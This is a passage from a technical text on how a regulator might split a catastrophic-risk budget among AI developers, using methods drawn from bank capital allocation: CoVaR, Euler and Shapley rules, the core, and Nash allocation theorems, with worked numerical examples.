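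The problem is worse under aggregate-then-allocate, because every split of the required total costs the same. In Armenti and colleagues' example, a regulator that asks two banks for €110 million and €500 million could just as well ask the first for €610 million and the second for nothing. They doubt that anyone would accept such an arbitrary allocation.

Armenti and colleagues could make the list of requirements unique by applying a separate strictly convex formula to each bank's loss, so that each further unit of loss counted for more, and adding up the results. But each requirement then depended only on that bank's own distribution of losses, and stayed the same whether the banks failed together or separately. To keep the list unique while accounting for this difference, they added a penalty for losses that occur together. In one of their two-bank examples, each bank's requirement was the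 sum of a part that depended on its own volatility and a systemic part, which was the same for both banks and rose with the correlation between their losses.

A list can be unfair even if it is the only one with the smallest total. Suppose A's model would cause 60 units of damage, and the regulator wants to prevent all of it. Each unit of A's effort prevents one unit of damage, and each unit of B's monitoring prevents two. The smallest total that prevents all the damage is 30 units, all from B, although A created the whole risk. Feinstein and colleagues warn that single lists of this kind can give some actors inappropriate charges, and that many rules in the literature have this problem.

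### Conditional measures such as CoVaR

If allocating by cost ignores responsibility, an alternative is to measure how much each actor contributes to the danger. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016) proposed CoVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, which here means the value-at-risk of the whole system given that one institution is in a particular condition. They measure an institution's contribution by how much the system's value-at-risk rises when that institution goes from its normal state into distress. On this view, a fair charge to the institution depends on the size of that increase.

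Analysts can estimate CoVaR from market data, which makes it useful for ranking banks, but it has serious faults as a rule for dividing a catastrophic-risk budget.

One limitation is that value-at-risk can miss rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 has a 4% chance in years when developer A is in distress, and can't happen otherwise. At 95% confidence, the system's value-at-risk is zero whether or not A is in distress, so A's measured contribution is zero. If the chance rises to 6%, the contribution jumps to 1,000. A regulator could use expected shortfall instead, which Feinstein and colleagues' framework allows.

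CoVaR also measures association, which can be a poor guide to responsibility. If two developers use the same faulty software from a supplier, both will be in distress whenever the system is. Each would appear to contribute the whole loss, even if neither made the other's position worse. Their contributions would add up to twice the loss, so a regulator would have to rescale them before using them as shares. Acharya and colleagues' measure instead conditions on the system being in crisis and estimates how much capital each bank would then lack.

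### The Euler rule

Other rules divide a given total exactly, based on how much each actor adds to it. They are usually designed for the aggregate-then-allocate approach.

In an example with three developers, A, B and C, the total damage is the sum of their individual damages, and the regulator again uses the worst-case rule, now with no tolerance. In one scenario, A causes damage of 60 and the others cause none. In another, B and C each cause damage of 60 because their models share a flaw, and A causes none. Damage in the worst scenario adds up to 120, so the three together need 120.

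The Euler rule charges each actor for the effect of a small change in its size. If uᵢ is the scale of actor i's activity, with 1 as its present scale, the charge is

Kᵢ = ∂ρ(u₁X₁ + … + u_N X_N)/∂uᵢ, evaluated at u₁ = … = u_N = 1.

If A grows by 1%, the worst-case loss stays at 120, so A's charge is zero. If B grows by 1%, the worst-case loss rises by 0.6, so B's charge is 60, and C's is the same. The charges add up to the total because the worst-case rule has the scaling property from the definition of coherence. With expected shortfall, an actor's Euler charge is its average loss in the cases that are worst for the group.

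This makes sense for the trading desks of a bank, which constantly make their positions slightly larger or smaller. A desk that pays its Euler charge faces the true cost of growing. The approach fits AI developers less well, because their most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, are not small changes in scale.

The rule can also be very unstable. If A's possible damage is 119 and everything else is unchanged, the worst scenario is still the one with B and C, so A is assigned nothing and the others are assigned 60 each. If A's damage rises to 121, A's scenario becomes the worst, so A is assigned all 121 and the others nothing. At exactly 120, the derivative doesn't exist. Estimates of catastrophic risk are far too rough to support a rule that can reassign all the risk over a difference of 2.

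*RiskTrace* (Sui and Tang, 2026) examined eleven real regulatory formulas for capital, margin and solvency, and found that Euler charges fail to divide the total correctly in seven. In one small example, two positions have sizes w₁ and w₂, and the total charge is the larger of 2 + w₁ + w₂ and 1 + 3w₁ + 2w₂. When both sizes are 1, the total charge is 6. The Euler rule assigns 3 to the first position and 2 to the second. One unit is left over because the 1 at the start of the second expression doesn't grow with either position.

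### The Shapley value

The Shapley value asks what an actor adds when it joins a group, instead of what it adds by growing slightly. Since the answer depends on who is already there, it averages over every order in which the actors could arrive. In a group of n actors, actor i pays

Kᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [ρ(X_S + Xᵢ) − ρ(X_S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, s is the number of actors in S, and X_S is their combined outcome. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

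In the example with three developers, each has a risk of 60 alone. A and B together also have a risk of 60, because their disasters happen in different scenarios, and the same is true of A and C. B and C together have a risk of 120, as do all three. The developers can arrive in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
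| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Under the Shapley value, A now receives a charge for the damage it could cause, but a smaller one than the others, because its disaster never coincides with theirs. The Shapley value is also much more stable than the Euler rule. If A's possible damage rises from 119 to 121, its charge rises only from about 59.3 to 61.

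Banks also have practical reasons to like the Shapley value. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, compared the main rules on test cases and realistic bank portfolios and concluded that it was the best compromise. Sui and Tang found that it divides the charge exactly in all eleven regulatory formulas, though only under restrictions in three of them. In their example with the leftover unit, it assigns 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4. This is the charge of 6 minus the 2 that the formula imposes even on an empty portfolio.

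The number of calculations grows roughly as n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, from 80 for five actors to more than ten million for twenty. Scaringi and Bianchetti show that random sampling makes the task manageable even for large banks, and the arithmetic would be easy with only a handful of frontier AI developers. The inputs would be harder to obtain, because a regulator would need to estimate the risk in a world where only A and C existed, and then in a world with only B. A bank can remove a trading desk from its model and run the model again, but nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without one of its leading companies.

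Shapley charges can also be negative. An actor that usually lowers the risk of the groups it joins, as a hedge does in finance, receives a credit. A credit may be right for a developer whose safety tools protect everyone else, but it doesn't work for a requirement that can't fall below zero. Scaringi and Bianchetti propose either replacing negative charges with zero or dropping their minus signs, and then rescaling all the charges to match the total. The second method seems a poor choice here because it would charge a developer for making others safer.

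### The core and an impossibility result

Three reasonable rules give three different allocations for the same developers. The table includes a simple rule that sets each developer's share in proportion to what it would need alone.

| Rule | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Euler | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley | 20 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

A and B would need only 60 if the regulator assessed them as a separate pair. The last column therefore gives them grounds to complain, under the proportional rule and the Shapley value, that they are covering part of C's share. The core is the set of divisions that assign every group at most what it would need by itself, so that no group has this complaint.

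Here the core contains only the Euler division. A and B may pay at most 60 together, so C must pay at least 60. By the same reasoning, B must pay at least 60, which leaves nothing for A to pay. This is a strange kind of fairness, because A can cause as much damage as B. A pays nothing only because the fund that covers B and C is also large enough to cover A's disaster. If each developer had to hold its own capital, A would need 60 like the others.

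When damages add up and the risk measure is coherent, the core is never empty. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator can assign each actor its loss in the scenario with the largest total loss. A group assessed alone would be assigned its loss in its own worst scenario, which is at least as large, so no group is assigned more than it would be alone. The same argument works for other coherent measures, with a weighted set of scenarios in place of a single one.

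If the risk measure isn't coherent, the core can be empty. In the earlier example, two developers with independent 4% chances of causing a loss each had a value-at-risk of 0 alone but 100 together. Any division of the 100 assigns at least one of them more risk than it has alone. The core is also empty, whatever the risk measure, when harm requires both of two companies' models, because each company is harmless alone and any division assigns some of the joint risk to at least one of them.

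The core matters most when groups can leave, as members of a clearing house can. A government can require every developer to take part, but a group that is assigned more risk than it would have alone might challenge the rule in court or move abroad, so the core still matters somewhat.

Csóka and Pintér (2016), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, proved that the conflict between these rules has no general solution. They asked for a rule that divides the total risk and meets three conditions:

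- the division is always in the core;
- two actors that add the same amount to every group pay the same;
- an actor that adds at least as much to every group as it did before pays at least as much as before.

No rule meets all three conditions for every set of risks, even if the risk measure is coherent. Only the Shapley value meets the last two, and in the example with A, B and C it falls outside the core. With two actors the Shapley value is always in the core, so the conflict can arise only with three or more.

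A regulator therefore has to give up at least one of the three properties, and if it can compel everyone to take part, the core is probably the easiest to give up. Equal treatment would be hard to abandon in public, and the condition on added risk stops a developer from lowering its charge by becoming more dangerous to every group.

### Why a well-behaved formula ignores the other actors

The impossibility result concerns the division of a fixed total. A formula could instead go straight from the uncertain outcomes X to a list of requirements r(X) = (r₁(X), …, r_N(X)), without finding a total first. In *On the Separability of Vector-Valued Risk Measures*, Ararat and Feinstein (2024) proved that if such a formula has the same good properties as an ordinary risk measure, it ignores every connection between the actors.

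They assume the following.

- Monotonicity: if every actor's outcome is at least as good in every scenario, nobody's requirement is higher.
- A ceiling: when all outcomes are certain, an actor's requirement stays below some limit that depends only on its own outcome. This holds, for example, if adding certain money to all positions lowers each actor's requirement by at least the amount that actor received.
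- Convexity: the condition defined earlier for risk measures holds for each actor's requirement.
- Lower semicontinuity, a technical condition: as a series of situations approaches a limit, the requirement at the limit is no higher than the requirements that lead up to it.

The formula must then have the form

r(X) = (r̄₁(X₁), …, r̄_N(X_N)),

in which each actor's requirement depends on its own outcome and nothing else. Ararat and Feinstein call this property separability.

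Their proof uses duality theory, but a short argument explains the result when all requirements are finite. If A's uncertain outcome stays fixed while B's moves along an infinite straight line, then by convexity A's requirement forms a convex curve along that line. A convex curve that slopes anywhere rises without limit in at least one direction. But monotonicity and the ceiling keep A's requirement below the limit for A's own worst case, however bad B's outcome becomes. The curve must therefore be flat, so B's outcome has no effect on A's requirement.

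A separable formula gives five developers the same requirements whether they always fail together or never do, so it can't distinguish the cases that make a shared budget necessary. It can still be safe, like the earlier shares of 0.2% or COSPAR's national shares, but the developers must then meet requirements set for the worst combination of failures, even when the actual risk is lower. It also can't set a stricter requirement for a developer whose failure would spread to the others.

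The set R(X) doesn't have this problem, since it can change shape when the connections between actors change. The problem arises when the regulator picks one list from the set using a formula that has all the properties above. Most existing rules avoid it by giving up convexity or monotonicity. Expressing risk as a return on a position instead of an amount of money doesn't easily avoid the problem. *Geometrically convex return risk measures on AM-algebras* (2026) contains similar separability results for measures of that kind. In one of them, a scaling condition is enough to make the requirements separable, even without convexity.

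An allocation can also be chosen through a game. The regulator sets a condition for each actor that takes the others' capital into account, and the actors determine the requirements by each trying to reduce their own. Armenti and colleagues had already described the search for an allocation as a non-cooperative game, in which each part of the system seeks its own lowest requirement and so affects the others. But their method minimizes the total, as a central planner would.

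A game can violate monotonicity, as we can see by changing the earlier example of two developers with safety spillovers, in which both spent 40. Suppose B's work becomes riskier, so that B needs a safety level of 63 instead of 60. The conditions become a = 60 − b/2 and b = 63 − a/2, which give a = 38 and b = 44. A's requirement falls by 2 even though B's work has become riskier, because A benefits from B's extra spending. Whether A deserves this reduction is open to argument. Because monotonicity fails, the theorem doesn't apply, and each requirement can depend on the other developer.

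Competition alone doesn't determine a single list, however. In the example with damages of 60 and 40, suppose the regulator checks only the combined outcome. At (60, 20), neither developer can cut its capital without making that outcome unacceptable, but the same is true at (40, 40) and at every list between them, so all of these lists are equilibria. Ararat and Feinstein therefore begin with a decomposition, which splits the aggregation function into one part per actor and makes each actor responsible for its own part.

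## The Nash allocation rule and its theorems

In the example with damages of 60 and 40, suppose the regulator divides its tolerance of 20 equally, so that each developer may leave at most 10 of its damage uncovered. A must then hold at least 50 and B at least 30, and (50, 30) is the only equilibrium. If A may leave 15 uncovered and B only 5, the equilibrium moves to (45, 35). The total is 80 either way, but by dividing the tolerance the regulator decides how much of the damage each developer must cover.

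In this case each condition depends only on the developer's own capital, so there is no real game. A game arises when one actor's capital also helps another meet its condition, as with the two developers whose safety work spills over. Ararat and Feinstein define one rule for both cases. *Systemic risk models for disjoint and overlapping groups with equilibrium strategies* (Feng, Fouque and colleagues, 2022) had already used Nash equilibrium in this field, for banks choosing which groups to join. In Ararat and Feinstein's model, banks instead choose how little capital to hold.

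### Splitting society's outcome into parts

A decomposition consists of aggregation functions Λ₁, …, Λ_N, one for each actor. The symbol m₋ᵢ denotes the capital of everyone except actor i. Ararat and Feinstein impose four conditions.

- Same domain: Λᵢ has a finite value for exactly the same outcomes and capital as Λ.
- Domination: Λ₁(x, m) + … + Λ_N(x, m) ≤ Λ(x, m) for all x and m.
- Self-feasibility: for each x there is a ceiling cᵢ such that Λᵢ(x, (cᵢ, m₋ᵢ)) ≥ 0, however little the others hold.
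- Self-infeasibility: for each x there is a floor fᵢ such that actor i fails with anything less than fᵢ, however much the others hold.

Domination means that society may do better than the parts indicate, but never worse. In the example above, a regulator could divide 16 of its 20 units of tolerance and keep 4 in reserve.

The ceiling means that every actor can pass without help if it commits enough. The floor is a weaker restriction than it looks, because it can be the point below which the model stops making sense. For instance, a bank can't have negative assets, so its floor may be zero, where it may rely entirely on payments from others.

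### The rule

A list of requirements r(X) = (r₁(X), …, r_N(X)) is a Nash allocation if, for every actor i,

rᵢ(X) = the least mᵢ such that Λᵢ(X, (mᵢ, r₋ᵢ(X))) is acceptable.

All N equations have to hold at once, since each requirement appears in the others' conditions. In the spillover example the parts are

Λ_A = a + b/2 − 60 and Λ_B = b + a/2 − 60,

and (40, 40) is the Nash allocation. If society's outcome is the sum of the two parts, the collective limit is a + b ≥ 80. The list (80, 0) would meet that limit too, but it isn't a Nash allocation. B would reach a safety level of only 40, and A could cut its spending to 60 and still pass.

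Each actor in this game wants to hold as little capital as possible and cares about a catastrophe only because of the regulator's condition. Other actors' capital matters to it only because that capital makes the condition easier to meet.

### Why a Nash allocation meets the collective limit

At a Nash allocation every actor's part is acceptable. This is enough to make society's outcome acceptable if the risk measure is coherent:

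ρ(Λ(X, m)) ≤ ρ(Λ₁(X, m) + … + Λ_N(X, m)) ≤ ρ(Λ₁(X, m)) + … + ρ(Λ_N(X, m)) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because society's outcome is at least as good as the sum of the parts, and a better outcome never needs more capital than a worse one. The second follows from subadditivity. The third holds because each actor passes its own test, so every term is at most zero.

Ararat and Feinstein also need two continuity conditions, one on the parts and one on the risk measure. Without them, an actor might pass with any amount above 50 but fail at exactly 50, so there would be no least acceptable amount.

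The argument holds for any list of capital amounts at which every part passes, even if some actor could still cut further. It can therefore also apply before the actors reach an equilibrium.

It does depend on coherence, though. Value-at-risk isn't coherent, and it fails in the earlier example, where two developers with independent 4% chances of causing a loss each pass alone but not together.

Convexity alone doesn't save the result. Ararat and Feinstein show this with the entropic risk measure, which gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. It accepts an outcome Y if the average of 1 − e^(−Y) is at least zero. Two banks each gain 2 or lose 0.5, with equal probability, and they always gain or lose together. For each bank the average is

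1 − (e^0.5 + e^(−2))/2 ≈ 0.108,

so each passes with no capital. Together they gain 4 or lose 1, and the average is

1 − (e^1 + e^(−4))/2 ≈ −0.368,

so the pair fails. In units of capital, each bank has about 0.11 to spare, but the two together are about 0.31 short.

A regulator setting a catastrophic-risk budget may well want a measure under which a loss ten times as large needs more than ten times the capital, but the guarantee does not cover such measures. The regulator could instead keep a coherent measure and build the extra weight into the aggregation function. It would then have to find parts whose sum never exceeds the weighted total, which may be hard when the extra weight applies to joint losses.

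Another solution, which Ararat and Feinstein don't discuss, is to multiply each part by N before testing it. If every NΛᵢ is acceptable under a convex measure, so is their average, which equals the sum of the parts. In the example, doubling a bank's outcome gives a gain of 4 or a loss of 1, so each bank would fail the test and have to add capital. But the test becomes stricter for everyone each time another actor joins.

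### How much one actor's capital helps another

Whether a Nash allocation exists, and whether it is the only one, depends on how far one actor's capital can replace another's. Ararat and Feinstein measure this with the self-preferential constant L. It is the most that one unit of another actor's capital can do for an actor's part, measured in units of its own capital. Formally, L is the smallest number such that

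Λᵢ(x, m + Lδeᵢ) ≥ Λᵢ(x, m + δeⱼ)

for all pairs of different actors i and j, all amounts δ ≥ 0, and all x and m in the domain. Here eᵢ stands for one unit of capital held by actor i. In words, an actor is at least as well off with Lδ more of its own capital as with δ more of someone else's.

In the spillover example, a unit of B's spending helps A half as much as a unit of A's own, so L = 1/2. L would be 1 if safety work helped everyone equally, and 0 if it helped only the developer that did it.

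L describes the strongest link in the system. If ten developers barely affect each other, except that one relies heavily on another's security tools in one unlikely scenario, that dependence sets L for all ten.

When L is below 1, no actor has a reason to fund another's safety. Ararat and Feinstein show this in a version of the game where banks may also put capital into each other. If bank A gives bank B one unit, this helps A's own part no more than keeping L units would. A could therefore keep L units, still pass, and save the rest, so all transfers are zero in every equilibrium of that game.

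### The existence and uniqueness theorem

Under the main theorem in the 2025 paper, at least one Nash allocation exists if L < 1, and exactly one exists if L < 1/(N − 1). Ararat and Feinstein prove both results by treating Nash allocations as fixed points, as in the earlier example with two developers.

Let φᵢ(m) be actor i's best response, the least capital that makes its part acceptable when the others hold m₋ᵢ. Let φ be the mapping with components φᵢ.

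The proof first shows that these responses lie in a box. Self-feasibility, applied to the worst possible outcomes, gives a ceiling c that no best response exceeds. Self-infeasibility, applied to the best possible outcomes, gives a floor. An actor's best response never rises when others hold more capital, so the responses are lowest when everyone else is at the ceiling. For any list between φ(c) and c, the best responses are at most c, and at least φ(c) because nobody in the list holds more than c. So φ maps this box into itself. In the spillover example, c is (60, 60) and φ(c) is (30, 30), so the box consists of the pairs where each developer spends between 30 and 60.

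The next step bounds how fast each actor's best response can change. If each of the other N − 1 actors cuts its capital by at most d, actor i can offset each cut with at most Ld of extra capital, so its best response rises by at most L(N − 1)d. The best-response mapping is therefore Lipschitz continuous with constant L(N − 1).

A mapping that limits changes in this way is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives at least one fixed point in the box. If L(N − 1) is also less than 1, the mapping shrinks the distance between any two lists by at least a fixed proportion, and Banach's theorem gives exactly one fixed point. Every fixed point lies in the box, so there can't be another outside it.

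For two actors, uniqueness needs only L < 1. The limit falls to 0.5 for three actors, 0.25 for five and about 0.11 for ten, because small effects accumulate. Ten developers that each replace 20% of a competitor's effort can together replace more than all of it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When L is above the limit, the theorem does not determine the number of Nash allocations, and there can still be exactly one. Suppose three developers each need a safety level of 60, and a unit of anyone's spending counts as 0.9 for each of the others. L is then 0.9, above the limit of 0.5. If T is total spending, a developer that spends m reaches a level of 0.1m + 0.9T. Every developer that spends anything spends just enough to reach 60, so they all spend the same amount. Each developer must spend something, because one would spend nothing only if 0.9T were at least 60, and then those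 that were spending would be above 60 and would cut back. The only Nash allocation is therefore about 21.4 each.

### The 2026 restatement

The existence proof needs only continuity, so any finite L is enough. Ararat and Feinstein dropped the condition on L for existence in the version of the theorem that Ararat presented at the Vienna University of Economics and Business in May 2026. In that version, every decomposition has at least one Nash allocation, and L matters only for uniqueness, where the limit is still 1/(N − 1).

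In exchange, they require stronger assumptions. Λ and its parts must be concave, which means roughly that each additional unit of capital helps no more than the one before. They must also be continuous wherever they are finite. The parts must add up to Λ exactly, which rules out keeping some tolerance in reserve. Each actor must also pass with room to spare at the ceiling, whereas before it only had to pass.

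The slides don't include a proof, but concavity helps because it gives a small margin to an actor that holds slightly more capital than it needs. That actor's position lies between one that just passes and one that passes comfortably. A small change in the others' capital can't use up the whole margin, so the actor's best response can't jump.

If best responses can jump, a Nash allocation may not exist. Suppose A must hold 10 unless B holds at least 5, B must hold 10 unless C holds at least 5, and C must hold 10 unless A holds at least 5. If A holds 10, C needs nothing, so B needs 10, so A needs nothing. If A holds nothing, C needs 10, so B needs nothing, so A needs 10. Both cases are contradictory, so this example has no Nash allocation. B's first 4.99 units leave A's requirement at 10 and the next 0.01 removes it entirely, so the example has no finite L and isn't concave. Safety measures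 that work only above a certain scale could create this problem.

In May 2026 the slides still cited the paper as a preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

### When the decomposition decides everything

Under aggregate-then-allocate, the game disappears. The regulator splits Λ₀, the formula that combines outcomes alone, into parts Λ₀ᵢ whose sum never exceeds it, and each actor's capital goes to its own part:

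Λᵢ(x, m) = Λ₀ᵢ(x) + mᵢ.

Nobody's capital appears in anyone else's part, so L = 0 and there is exactly one Nash allocation. As Ararat and Feinstein show, it is

rᵢ(X) = ρ(Λ₀ᵢ(X)).

Each developer holds enough to cover the part that the regulator assigned to it. With damages of 60 and 40 and a tolerance of 20, if the regulator assigns each developer its own damage and half the tolerance, the allocation is (50, 30). If it assigns all the damage and all the tolerance to developer A, the allocation is (80, 0). Both are Nash allocations, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Choosing the parts therefore raises all the fairness questions that the Euler rule and the Shapley value are meant to answer.

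The same happens under allocate-then-aggregate if society's outcome is a sum of one term per actor and each actor is responsible for its own term. The requirements then depend only on each actor's own outcome, as in a separable formula, and not on whether disasters coincide.

Where capital does affect others, the decomposition can determine whether the answer is unique. Ararat and Feinstein give an example with three banks, no uncertainty and

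Λ = 1.5m₁ + 1.5m₂ + 2.25m₃ − 3,

where no bank may hold less than zero. If each bank answers for its own term and a third of the constant, the only Nash allocation is (2/3, 2/3, 4/9). But the regulator could also use these parts, which have the same sum:

Λ₁ = m₁ + 0.75m₃ − 1

Λ₂ = m₂ + 0.75m₃ − 1

Λ₃ = 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₂ + 0.75m₃ − 1.

When the first two banks just pass, m₁ and m₂ both equal 1 − 0.75m₃. Substituting this into the third part gives zero for any m₃, so the third bank just passes as well. There are therefore infinitely many Nash allocations, given by (1 − t, 1 − t, 4t/3) for every t from 0 to 1.

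L is 0.75 here, because a unit from the third bank does three-quarters as much for the first bank as one of the first bank's own units. An allocation exists because L is below 1, but L is above the limit of 0.5 for three banks.

The allocations in this family differ widely. At t = 0 the first two banks hold 1 each and the third holds nothing. At t = 1 the third holds 4/3 and the others nothing. The total falls from 2 to 4/3 as t goes from 0 to 1, so the Nash allocation with the smallest total puts the whole burden on the third bank. The first two banks therefore have good reason to insist on t = 1, and the third has good reason to insist on t = 0.

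A regulator could therefore look for a decomposition with a low L. Ararat and Feinstein suggest first assigning the terms that clearly belong to individual actors, then splitting the remainder. In their example, society's outcome is the sum of a separate term for each bank and a common term that depends on the banks' average position. Each bank takes its own term and a fixed share of the common term. They prove that, under mild conditions, some way of splitting the remainder has the lowest possible L.

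Suppose one more unit of a bank's own capital adds 1 to its own term and 0.25 to its share of the common term, while a unit of another bank's capital adds only 0.25 to that share. To the first bank, a unit of the other's capital is then worth 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 units of its own. If its share of the common term were three times as large, the figure would be 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. Giving one actor most of the responsibility for a common danger therefore tends to raise L and make uniqueness harder to guarantee. But a low L does not mean the allocation is fair, since L can be 0 even when one developer bears the whole burden.

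Ararat and Feinstein's results are weaker for a common rescue fund. Any decomposition that works without the fund also works with it, because a fund can only improve society's outcome, but the parts are then set as if the fund did not exist. In the earlier example, the developers' damages of 60 and 40 never occur in the same year. If each may leave 10 uncovered, the rule requires 50 and 30, or 80 in total, although a fund of 40 would be enough. Ararat and Feinstein leave a better decomposition for future work.

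### Banks that owe one another money

The most developed application uses a model of debt by Eisenberg and Noe. Each bank owes money to other banks and to society, which here means everyone outside the banking system. Let πᵢⱼ be the share of bank i's total debts that it owes to bank j, and πᵢ₀ the share that it owes to society. A bank pays in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, in proportion to what it owes. If bank i has assets xᵢ and capital mᵢ, its total payment is

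pᵢ = the smaller of its total debts and xᵢ + mᵢ + π₁ᵢp₁ + … + π_Nᵢp_N.

The payments depend on each other, so the equations have to be solved together. Ararat and Feinstein use a small system in which both banks owe society 1, bank 1 also owes bank 2 1, and bank 2 also owes bank 1 0.5. Suppose bank 1 has assets of 1 and bank 2 has assets of 0.5 (these asset figures are invented). Then bank 1 can pay 1.4 of the 2 it owes, and bank 2 can pay 1.2 of its 1.5. Society receives 0.7 from bank 1 and 0.8 from bank 2, for a total of 1.5 of the 2 it is owed.

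The regulator doesn't mind if a bank fails, only if society goes unpaid. It requires that society receive at least a fraction γ of what the banks owe it. This condition has a natural decomposition, in which each bank must pay at least the fraction γ of its own debts to society:

Λᵢ = πᵢ₀pᵢ − γ × (what bank i owes society).

With γ = 95% and the assets above, the Nash allocation is 0.425 for bank 1 and −0.025 for bank 2. Bank 2 could not meet its condition before, but once bank 1 has enough capital to pay 95% of its debts, bank 2 receives 0.95 from it and can give up 0.025 of its own money. A separable formula leaves out this kind of interaction.

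In this model, L is at most the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. The proof uses the fact that, if a failing bank passes on every euro it receives, πᵢⱼ can serve as the probability that a euro at bank i goes next to bank j. A euro given to bank i helps another bank only if it reaches that bank before it reaches society, where it stays. It goes to society at the first step with probability πᵢ₀, so the chance that it ever reaches the other bank is at most 1 − πᵢ₀. If every bank owes something to society, L is therefore below 1 and a Nash allocation exists.

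Uniqueness is harder to guarantee, because each bank must owe society more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of its total debts, where N is the number of banks. That is more than half with three banks and more than 98.8% with 87. The condition may be much stricter than necessary. Ararat and Feinstein couldn't construct any case in this model with more than one Nash allocation, and whether one exists is an open question.

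Uniqueness has been proved for any number of banks when there is no uncertainty about their assets. The proof also gives a procedure for computing the answer. It starts by assuming that every bank pays exactly the fraction γ of its debts, and calculates the capital each would need to do so. Some banks may need no assets of their own because they receive enough from others. The procedure sets those banks' assets to zero, recalculates all the payments, and repeats until no more banks join the group, which takes at most N rounds.

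When assets are uncertain, one convex optimization problem is enough to find a Nash allocation:

minimize m₁ + … + m_N, subject to every Λᵢ(X, m) being acceptable.

Convex problems are comparatively easy to solve even with many banks, but mapping the whole set R(X) quickly becomes impractical as the number of banks grows. This problem differs from the least-total rule of the previous section only in requiring that each bank's part be acceptable, as well as society's outcome.

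The solution is a Nash allocation because some of the money banks pay out goes to society. Suppose that, at the solution, bank i could cut its capital by δ and still pass its test. If it does so, and each other bank j is given πᵢⱼδ, the amount bank i would have passed on to it out of that money, then every bank still passes. But the total capital has fallen by πᵢ₀δ, the share that would have gone to society, which contradicts the total already being as low as possible.

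The shortcut works for money because a bank can pay each euro to only one creditor. A safety method can help several developers at once, so the list with the smallest total may not be a Nash allocation. In an invented example, A needs a safety level of 10 and gets no help from others. B and C each need 60, and every unit of A's spending counts as 0.6 for both of them. The Nash allocation is (10, 54, 54), with a total of 118. The list with the smallest total that meets all three conditions is (100, 0, 0), but A could cut its spending from 100 to 10 and still meet its own condition. So a regulator of AI developers can't assume that minimizing the total subject to each developer's condition will produce an allocation in which no developer wants to change its own spending.

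### What the rule costs in two numerical tests

Ararat and Feinstein first applied the rule to the two banks described above, with γ = 95%. Each bank's assets were now equally likely to be any amount from zero to its total debts, and the two banks' assets tended to rise and fall together. They used 1,000 simulated scenarios and two risk measures. Under the first, an outcome is acceptable if it is at least zero on average. The second is the 5% expected shortfall. "Least total" is the smallest amount of capital that meets the collective limit.

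| Method | Risk measure | Nash, bank 1 | Nash, bank 2 | Nash total | Least total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-then-allocate | Average | 0.277 | 0.166 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| Aggregate-then-allocate | Expected shortfall | 0.872 | 0.830 | 1.702 | 1.687 |
| Allocate-then-aggregate | Average | 0.920 | 0.150 | 1.070 | 1.069 |
| Allocate-then-aggregate | Expected shortfall | 1.357 | 0.402 | 1.759 | 1.728 |

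The Nash total can't be below the least total, because every Nash allocation meets the collective limit. The two totals are equal in the first row, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With expected shortfall and capital in place beforehand, the Nash total is about 1.8% higher, because each bank has to pass in its own worst cases, which are not always the worst cases for society.

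A rescue fund would need less than either. Under allocate-then-aggregate, the Nash totals exceed what the fund would need by about 9% for the average and 7% for expected shortfall.

The split between the banks changes more than the total does. With expected shortfall, the two hold similar amounts if the capital arrives after the losses, but bank 1 holds more than three times as much as bank 2 if the capital is there beforehand. Bank 1 has the larger debts and owes half of them to bank 2, so its capital also protects bank 2, which can then hold less. A regulator might find this reasonable because bank 1 is the one whose losses can spread to the other. The Nash allocation doesn't always require more capital from both banks than the list with the smallest total does. When the test is the average, bank 2 holds 0.150 under the Nash rule but would hold 0.170 under that list.

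The larger test used 87 banks from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test. Ararat and Feinstein reduced each bank's assets by 10% of its total exposures and required that society receive 97.5% of what it was owed.

| Rule | Total capital, in millions of euros |
|---|---|
| Nash allocation | 728,321.1 |
| Least total | 728,316.4 |

In this case, making every bank responsible for its own debts to society cost an extra €4.7 million out of more than €728 billion, or less than a thousandth of one percent.

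The test is limited, however. Each bank's loss was a known amount, so every coherent risk measure gives the same answer and how the banks' losses coincide has no effect. In the two-bank example, where it did have an effect, the extra cost was higher. The dataset also gives only each bank's total debt to the others, so Ararat and Feinstein had to reconstruct who owed what to whom, and they used a single reconstruction.

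For many banks the two rules give nearly the same requirement. But under the least total, a few banks "freeload", as Ararat and Feinstein put it. Their requirements are large negative amounts, so they could take money out while other banks hold more to compensate. Only four of the 87 banks have a lower requirement under the least total than under the Nash rule. Freeloading is possible because the collective limit applies only to what society receives from all the banks together, so a bank that pays society far too little can pass if the rest pay slightly more than they need to. The natural decomposition prevents this by holding each bank to 97.5% of its own debts.

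## Whether self-interested reductions keep the collective limit

The outcome of a round of self-interested cuts depends on what the regulator requires each actor to keep acceptable, as the freeloading in the European test did.

### Three rules for cutting

Take the earlier example of two developers with safety spillovers, but let each need a level of 10 instead of 60. (The numbers in this section are invented unless they come from a named work.) Their parts are

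Λ₁ = m₁ + m₂/2 − 10 and Λ₂ = m₂ + m₁/2 − 10.

Society's outcome is the sum of the parts, so the collective limit is m₁ + m₂ ≥ 13.33. Each developer wants to spend as little as possible. The regulator can choose among three rules.

| A developer may cut as long as | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| its own part stays acceptable | only (6.67, 6.67) |
| every part stays acceptable | (6.67, 6.67), and every list on the straight lines from there to (20, 0) and (0, 20) |
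| society's outcome stays acceptable | every list with a total of 13.33, from (13.33, 0) to (0, 13.33) |

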